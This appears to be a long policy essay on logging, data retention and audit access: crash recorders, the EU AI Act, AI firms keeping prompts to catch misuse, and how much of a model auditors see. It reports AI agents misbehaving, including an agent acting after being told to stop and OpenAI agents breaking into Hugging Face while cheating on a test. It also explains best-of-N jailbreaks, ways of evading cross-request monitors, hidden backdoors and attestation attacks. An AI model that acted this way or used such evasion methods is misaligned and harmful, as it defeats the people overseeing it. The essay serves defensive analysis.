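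Continuous recording is better than a crash recorder at finding rare errors that usually do no harm. If a detector loses sight of pedestrians for half a second once in 1,000 hours, a crash recorder may never save an example. But a company does not need to record every customer's journeys to find such errors, because a few hundred test cars with trained drivers who have agreed to the recording would supply many of them.

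### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. Its logging duties cover other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks patients by urgency in an emergency department.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The log must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. The Act sets no sampling rate, and it specifies the log's contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

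Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

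The AI Act therefore sets a minimum for logging, and the GDPR sets a maximum that depends on the purpose. A legal duty to keep a log for six months is probably sufficient grounds for keeping it that long. A hospital that wants to keep it for two years needs a separate reason, and the possibility that the log might be useful is not enough.

Official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together has been slow. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, said that guidelines written with the European Commission would appear later that year. In March, Bertuzzi reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (2026) that a draft with practical examples would go out for consultation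 in the coming months. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), written in the week the European Parliament approved the postponement, suggested that a final version might be ready by the end of the year.

In the meantime, a hospital can reduce what it logs without losing much evidence. Suppose the triage software ranks 200 patients a day. Six months of logs then hold about 36,600 entries, and if each one copies the patient's symptoms and history, the log is a second set of medical records. Each entry could instead hold:

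- the time and the model version
- a random case number
- the ranking, and whether a nurse changed it
- a hash of the input, meaning a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anybody alters the input

The input stays in the medical record, which the hospital keeps anyway. An investigator looks up the case, checks that the hash still matches and reruns the model. If a nurse has since corrected a blood pressure reading, the hash will not match, so the hospital also has to keep earlier versions of the record.

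A six-month retention period can be too short for patients. Someone harmed in January may not complain until October, after the hospital has lawfully deleted the log. The German rule for cars suggests deleting ordinary entries on schedule and keeping those connected with an accident for longer. This works only if staff report the accident before the scheduled deletion.

### A store of 800,000 cars

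In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars in cloud storage that outsiders could access. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of the cars. A whistleblower had alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which told the company.

Volkswagen said it used the data to improve batteries and charging software. That purpose hardly requires a precise history of where each car was parked, so minimisation would have removed the most harmful part before anybody made a mistake. Images also carry a risk of misuse by insiders. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system.

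The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles advise processing data inside the car where possible. They warn that location data can reveal where people live, work and worship, and that speed combined with a precise location may amount to evidence of an offence.

### Ways to keep less

**Overwriting** is the simplest protection. A recorder that continually overwrites data older than 20 seconds keeps no lasting record of an ordinary journey that could leak. The period can vary by signal. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R160* (2026), a proposal from the associations of carmakers and suppliers, would have the recorder cover drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240. Warnings are rare, so ten minutes of them may take less memory than 20 seconds of speed data, although they reveal more about the driver. According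 to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany supported including such warnings, while a representative of American carmakers stressed that the recorder was not meant as a research tool.

A recording trigger that depends on a learned component can miss that component's failures. For example, a draft amendment to Regulation 160 would also save data when the emergency braking system demands braking. That would record many collisions with pedestrians, but not those in which the system never detected the pedestrian. A better set of triggers would include some that do not depend on the model, such as a bumper sensor, hard braking by the driver or a button that a passenger can press.

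Storing data in the car forces a thief to break into cars one at a time, but it leaves the evidence with a person who may want to get rid of it, and a fire can destroy it. Uploading the data puts the evidence in the manufacturer's hands instead. After a Tesla killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the car sent a snapshot of the crash to the company. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers it could not find the data, and that their expert then recovered the snapshot from the car's computer. Tesla called its failure an honest mistake. A jury later held the company partly responsible for the crash. Keeping one copy in the car and a sealed copy elsewhere would make such disputes easier to resolve.

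**Pseudonyms** replace the owner's name or the car's number with a code. They protect pedal positions well but locations badly, because a car parked outside the same house every night can be traced to its owner. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found in *Unique in the Crowd* that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone records they studied. Der Spiegel could also link some of the Volkswagen data to individual politicians. Changing the code every day helps only if the company also removes the start and end of each journey.

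**Sealed access** lets a car store a detailed record that no single party can read at will. A working group of the engineers' association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt something similar. It feared that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data, so it wanted encrypted keys to lock out everyone except the owner and those with a legal right to the record. NHTSA declined because the idea was outside the scope of its rule.

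To seal the record after a crash, the car could encrypt it with a fresh key, split the key into three shares and delete its own copy. The owner, the manufacturer and the accident authority would each get one share, and any two shares would open the record. The manufacturer could then not read the record alone, and the owner could not block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. If each party has a 1% chance of losing its share, the chance that nobody can open the record is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. In the United States the owner would also need a complete key, because the data belong to the owner.

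The seal does not limit what happens after somebody opens it, so the authority needs to log who reads what, as hospitals do for break-glass access. The seal also does not protect bystanders, who hold no share.

NHTSA's study suggests a way to decide how much data learned components should record. Companies already have full recordings of crashes and near misses from test cars. They could give investigators shortened versions, such as 20 seconds of signals, then the same signals with detector outputs, then with images added, and see how much the investigators need to identify the same cause as colleagues with the full log. If images from the last 20 seconds are enough in 95 crashes out of 100, a company that stores every journey would need another reason, such as retraining, to keep the rest. Retraining requires many images of unusual objects but rarely requires knowing which car took them.

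## Whether AI companies should keep customers' prompts to detect misuse

Misuse of an AI service often has no clear event, like the crash that determines which seconds a crash recorder saves, to show which prompts are worth keeping. Someone planning to break into a company's network might ask a model on Monday how to list the machines on a network, on Tuesday how a certain login system handles errors, and on Thursday how to compress a large folder. System administrators ask the same questions every day, so a filter that evaluates each request without keeping earlier ones has no basis for refusing.

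AI companies want to keep prompts (the text that customers send) and the model's replies for a while so they can search them for patterns of misuse. Some business customers insist that the supplier keep neither (zero data retention). In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at first resolved this conflict differently, but by November their designs looked much alike.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

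Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. If a filter stops 99% of the variations and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one through in 300 attempts. A system that kept earlier prompts would have a record of the nearly identical prompts refused from one account, and could suspend the account after the first twenty.

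OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of attackers who coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also mentions an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, a problem nobody can recognise from the later action alone.

Keeping prompts helps detect misuse because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest customer. One such request raises the probability of an attacker to about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to act on, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can never get past that figure. Twenty such requests from the same account would raise it to 99% if each were independent evidence. They rarely are, since an honest security tester would also send many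 requests of the same kind, so the true probability would be lower.

With the same numbers, storing prompts for longer can make detection much more likely. If the attacker sends one such request every two days, a 30-day store holds 15 of them, which gives a detection probability of about 77%. A seven-day store holds at most four, which gives 0.2%. An attacker who sends one a week would escape detection with either store, while an automated best-of-N attack may be over in an hour.

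The supplier could keep a running score for each account instead of the prompts, which would expose much less. But a score covers only the patterns that developers knew about when the request arrived. If they discover a new kind of attack in July, they need the prompts from June to see who has already used it.

### Why customers want nothing kept

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the objections of more than 100 business customers. A company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit the new data store. Many companies must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. They told Anthropic that if a person has to check a suspicious conversation, it must be one of their own staff.

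Stored prompts can also be stolen. If a bank sends 10,000 prompts a day and the supplier keeps them for 30 days, about 300,000 are in storage at any time, so a thief who breaks in once gets a month of the bank's prompts. If the supplier keeps nothing, the thief gets only what passes through during the break-in.

Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over stored conversations. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. A promise to delete conversations after 30 days is therefore weaker than a promise not to store them, and Anthropic's rule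 makes an exception for data that the law requires it to keep.

### From the June rule to the November release

The dispute concerned a minority of customers. Other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through an API, and OpenAI keeps the API's logs for up to 30 days by default. It grants zero retention only to customers it has approved. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes.

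On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and required all customers to accept 30 days of storage. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation, and only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers' software prevented copying and recorded each access in a log they could not alter.

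In a risk report quoted by Business Today, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, particularly if competitors did not follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, the company did not impose a similar rule on the latest version of Opus, another of its models, but customers still objected.

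On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, which it began to roll out in September. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of suspected misuse, and the customer gets the full alert. In a separate statement that month, OpenAI said that its systems discard the text after analysing it.

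Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. The company had called storage essential in June but did without it for some customers for about 12 weeks.

The early release came on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and replies, but can do so in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans. If a scan finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation, and Anthropic gets one without the content. The September announcement had mentioned only the alert to the customer.

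| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's November release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of a suspicious conversation | Model → Anthropic's store → scan → Anthropic's reviewer | Model → store under the customer's control → scan → customer's staff | Model → customer's cloud account → scan → customer's staff |
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud provider if the customer buys through Amazon or Google | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
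| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer in full; Anthropic gets no content |
| Who can act | Anthropic, after reading the text | OpenAI, on the signal alone; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic knows only that there was an alert |

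"Zero retention" has exceptions at every supplier. OpenAI must by law report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so it keeps flagged images for a person to review, even if the customer has chosen zero retention. According to Business Standard, Google may keep prompts for 30 days when a customer connects Google's model to Google Maps.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. In one mode, it keeps the content encrypted on its own systems and bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read what the classifiers flag. So OpenAI also thinks a supplier's staff sometimes have to read the text, and its policy differs from Anthropic's June rule mainly in the default.

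### When the customer is the attacker

Customer-held storage works best against someone using a company's stolen login. The company wants to catch the thief, and its security staff can recognize unusual activity, such as code written at three in the morning from an accounts department login. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business logins.

If the customer is the attacker, the alert tells them which conversation was flagged, and they can vary their method until the alerts stop. They can also delete the stored text or edit it before they appeal. OpenAI's fallback modes are a slow remedy because OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first.

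The supplier can detect tampering without keeping the text by storing a hash, as in the hospital's triage log. When the model answers a request, the customer's storage adds a long random number to the text, and the supplier keeps a hash of the two together. The supplier cannot recover the prompt from the hash, and the random number prevents it from testing guesses. If the customer later submits an altered conversation in an appeal, the hash will not match, and a customer who cannot produce the conversation at least loses the appeal.

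A record of only the category and severity of suspected misuse does not help the supplier decide what to do on the day of the alert. Suppose it has 10,000 business customers, of whom five are attackers, and its scan catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.05% of honest customers. It then flags about nine customers, four of them attackers. A reviewer who could read the conversations would probably tell them apart in an afternoon. Without the conversations, the supplier has to either suspend all nine, including five honest customers, one of which may be a hospital, or ask them to explain, which won't identify the attackers because they will offer explanations too.

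Attackers can also spread their requests over several customers. If they have stolen logins from five companies and send four of the twenty suspicious requests through each, every company's store holds only four. The supplier would see the pattern if it held all the text in one place, but not if five separate scans each found too little to report. Anthropic's June rule only partly avoided this problem, because text from customers who bought through Amazon's or Google's cloud stayed there.

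Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team now also has to review the alerts. If a large bank holds 100,000 conversations a day and the scan wrongly flags one in 10,000, its staff have ten false alarms to check every day. At half an hour each, that is five hours' work, which a bank can staff. A clinic with 500 conversations a day would get a false alarm only about every 20 days but may have nobody qualified to read it.

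Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the supplier to keep the alert. Since November, Anthropic's design has also left the case with the customer and the alert with the supplier. Both companies still think somebody must store the text.

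The risk from hostile customers depends on who can get these arrangements. Both companies restrict them to eligible customers, and a criminal would find it easier to open an ordinary account. Resellers are a more likely source of misuse. A start-up with zero retention may pass on requests from thousands of people it has never met, and OpenAI makes the start-up responsible for their conduct. A supplier could reasonably offer customer-held storage to a bank whose users are all employees and refuse it to a company that resells access to strangers.

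### Checking that nobody can read the text

A scanner cannot search text encrypted this way without decrypting it, so Anthropic's or OpenAI's software reads the prompts even if no employee does. The customer needs some assurance about what that software can send back to the company.

The alert can be limited to a few bits of information. If it has 16 categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible alerts, so each one carries at most six bits. A scanner designed to leak a customer's contract could not fit the contract into a single alert. This protects the customer only if something outside the scanner enforces the format and limits how many alerts the scanner can send.

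Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on such systems, argues that technical guarantees are stronger and easier to audit than policy alone. One technique is remote attestation:

1. The processor loads the scanner into an isolated area of memory and calculates a fingerprint of the program.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
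3. The customer's key server compares it with the fingerprint of a version that somebody trusted has examined.
4. The server releases the decryption key only if they match.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new version of the scanner has a new fingerprint. If the supplier changes its detection rules every week to keep up with attackers, somebody has to examine each new version or trust it without checking. Showing the rules to every customer would also reveal them to any attackers among those customers.

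OpenAI is extending the same approach to the model itself. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a closed test in November of Private Inference, which processes prompts in isolated hardware to protect them while the model works on them. Any filter that checks individual requests would then also have to run inside that hardware, because it could not read the prompts from outside.

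### Replaying known attacks

The companies' announcements include no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much safety a customer gives up by holding its own logs. Anthropic's 12 weeks without storage cannot show this either, because nobody kept the text needed to check for missed attacks.

Both companies have the conversations from misuse campaigns they have already caught, mostly on accounts whose text they store. They could mix these with ordinary traffic and run the scanner over the mixture one request at a time, one customer at a time, and over all customers together. The difference between the first two results would show how much storing text improves detection, and the difference between the last two would show how much detection suffers when customers hold the text instead of the supplier. Old campaigns are easier to find than new ones, and the companies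 never caught the stealthiest, so outside testers should also run new campaigns with the suppliers' consent. Some of the testers should act as hostile customers who receive the alerts and adapt to them.

The test needs a fair number of campaigns. If one design catches 40 out of 50 and another catches 30 out of a different 50, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. With 200 campaigns per design, the margin falls to about 9 points. Running the same campaigns through every design would reduce it further.

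The testers should also record how many honest customers each design would have suspended and how long it takes to raise an alert, since an attack may finish between two scans. If scanning one customer at a time finds nearly as many campaigns as scanning all customers together, suppliers have little reason to keep the text of customers they have vetted. If it finds far fewer, the result would support Anthropic's June rule for the most capable models, and banks and hospitals would then have to choose between handing over their prompts and using a weaker model.

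## How much of a model certifiers and auditors should see

A certifier or auditor who can only send queries to a model may miss a fault that would be plain from its weights or training data. But AI companies have reasons to limit further access, because each additional person with access or copy of the material gives a thief another way in and may expose trade secrets or personal data.

### What each level of access reveals

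The case for opening up comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They call an audit black-box if the auditor can only send queries and white-box if the auditor can also work with the weights and internal calculations. They add a third kind, access to documents, code and data from outside the model itself. Auditors also learn from talking to staff, which makes four levels:

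| Access | What an auditor can test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the model gives harmful or wrong answers to the inputs the auditor tries | Little beyond the answers, though somebody could train a copy on them |
| Internals | Whether a calculated attack breaks the model, and whether a little retraining brings out a dangerous ability | The weights |
| Documents and data | What caused a fault, and whether the company's own tests were good enough | Personal data and trade secrets |
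| Staff | Whether the company follows its own rules, and what nobody wrote down | Whatever the staff know |

Suppose somebody has planted a fault that appears only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁰ such sequences, so an auditor who tries a million at random has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of finding it. An auditor with the training data could search for the examples that taught the model the fault.

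*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic researchers, comes close to testing this directly. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. But the experiment used only one model, and only one team was limited to queries. Because the other three teams had both the weights and the training data, the result also cannot show which mattered more. A larger trial, with many planted faults and several teams at each level of access, would provide much more useful evidence on this dispute.

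More access does not guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even an auditor with the weights could not find it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum access an audit needs, on the grounds that they work on any kind of model, show how the system would really behave, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already addressed that question for GPT-4 when its team was part of another organisation, ARC. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC would have to test the final version and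 do its own fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

Query access has since become deeper. In June, METR (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could query the final model, a "railfree" version, and a version that showed its raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. METR also received answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text.

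Documents let an outsider check a company's claims without access to the model's weights. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test results and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed, among other things, whether the report gave adequate evidence for its major claims. Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished material with METR, and the review tries to mark which conclusions rely on it.

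### Why companies restrict access to weights

A 2024 RAND report examined how to prevent the theft of model weights, which would give a thief the benefit of an expensive training run without the safeguards. It advises developers to keep copies on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can reach them, and harden the interfaces through which anyone uses the model. There are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states.

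Giving an auditor a copy of the weights goes against the first two pieces of advice, but the extra copy matters more than the extra person. Suppose 500 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of leaking them or losing a login to someone who does. The chance of a leak is then about 22% a year. Six auditors working under the same conditions add about 0.2 percentage points. If the company instead sends a copy to the auditors' own office, which has a 2% chance a year of a successful break-in, that adds about 1.6 points. These figures are invented, but the second arrangement is worse whenever a break-in at the office is more likely than a leak through the six auditors.

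Weights are also hard to steal because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. If an auditor's machine can send out at most a gigabyte a day, smuggling out the model would take almost three years. But a trade secret such as the model's architecture (the design of its layers and how they connect) might fit on a page, and a person could memorize it. RAND's argument therefore supports limits on copies and connections much better than it supports limits on what auditors may read or whom they may meet.

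Since 2024 it has also become clearer that the test itself may do damage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an outside tester who runs them needs containment as good as the developer's, even if nobody is trying to steal anything.

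### What the law lets an assessor demand

Some high-risk AI systems in the EU need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. Annex VII of the EU AI Act gives that body access in stages:

1. It examines the provider's technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. This can be a remote connection with security safeguards.
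3. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it.
4. It gets the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

Showing auditors the training data before the model makes sense for the provider's security, because a thief could use stolen weights at once but would still need an expensive training run to build a model from stolen data. For a patient whose scan is in the data, the opposite order would be safer.

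Article 78 is meant to protect both. It requires notified bodies, national authorities and the European Commission to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must secure and delete once they no longer need them. A company can complain after a breach of these duties, but the duties do not prevent a burglary at the notified body's office. For AI systems that the police or immigration authorities develop themselves in certain sensitive areas, the Act goes further and requires the technical documentation to stay on those authorities' premises.

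Few notified bodies will have used these powers yet, because the requirements they check do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Many systems will never undergo assessment by a notified body. Providers of software that ranks job applicants, for example, check their own compliance.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules, which require their providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, large providers are asked to describe their sources and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper can learn from this that a developer copied its website, but the summary is of almost no use to an auditor looking for one poisoned file or one patient's record.

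The Commission can see much more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce its powers to demand documents and to evaluate a general-purpose model, with the help of independent experts if it wishes. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate is meant for cases where documents are not enough or where the Commission is investigating risks on a European scale.

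American rules depend more on the companies' consent. Illinois's SB 315 has terms on external auditors. In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

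### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, had six days on site in all. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Access is of little use to auditors if they don't have time to read the material.

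That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Negotiations then turned to what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having employees watch evaluators at work or barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both companies disputed parts of this account.

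On 15 October Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

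Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work. These limits match the risk fairly well, since they restrict information that a person could remember and take elsewhere.

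Anthropic gives METR this access because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

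OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate scope for each:

| Team | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview; findings from interviews need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
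| METR | Checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics replied that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other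 staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, apparently over information they shared in an outside collaboration, called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge. Former employees may have a grievance, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but the terms are public and fall short of an employee's access.

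Security explains some of these limits better than others. A ban on taking checkpoints home protects the weights. A list of approved interviewees instead protects trade secrets, and perhaps the company's reputation, and an auditor cannot tell which of these is the reason for it. A better rule would allow private interviews and require auditors to keep anything unrelated to risk confidential. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

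Apollo's terms also include a safeguard that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it weakens the conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for that work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station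 inside large banks, though a bank cannot choose its examiner or ask it to leave, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

### Checking a model without taking a copy

Embedded teams do **on-site review**. It works for a model of any size, and the weights stay where they are. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months of skilled work. The review gives the public no direct proof, because readers have to trust the reviewers and cannot see what was redacted. It also doesn't show that customers get the model the reviewers examined. The company could give the reviewers a hash of the weights to publish, but only someone who can see the weights in service could compare it.

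**Secure enclaves**, the isolated hardware that OpenAI wants to use for scanning customers' prompts, can make that comparison automatically. The company loads its weights, the auditor loads its test questions, and an agreed program releases only the result, so neither side sees the other's material. The fingerprint that the processor signs covers the weights as well as the program. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for such audits and ran standard tests on the open model Llama 3.1.

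Running a model inside a trusted execution environment slows it only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown below 7% for typical language-model queries and almost none for a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. The weakness is that auditors must trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that sign attestations. The attack needs physical access to the server. The audited company owns the server, so it is the party best placed to cheat. The test could run in a neutral data centre instead, but then the company would have to send its weights off-site.

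**Cryptographic proofs** need no trusted chip. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier check that the committed weights produced this answer to this input without learning anything else about them. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang generated a proof for a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed a test of 1,000 questions would take up to ten days on one machine. If the time grows in proportion to size, each question to a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours.

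Proofs about training exist only for much smaller models. *ZkAudit*, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, proves that a committed model came from a committed set of training data. It can then be used to answer questions about both, such as whether the data included a certain copyrighted work. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. It keeps the weights and the data secret but reveals the architecture, which Anthropic would rather not show METR.

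Enclaves and proofs suit a certifier with a fixed test better than an investigator who does not yet know what to look for, because they cannot show whether the auditor asked the right questions. They are good for detecting model substitution. Suppose a company passes its audit with one model and then answers 5% of customers' requests with a cheaper, less careful one. If the company has to sign every answer, an auditor can collect 100 signed answers at random from customers and demand a proof for each. The chance of catching at least one substitute is over 99%, and the proofs would take about a day for a 13-billion-parameter model.
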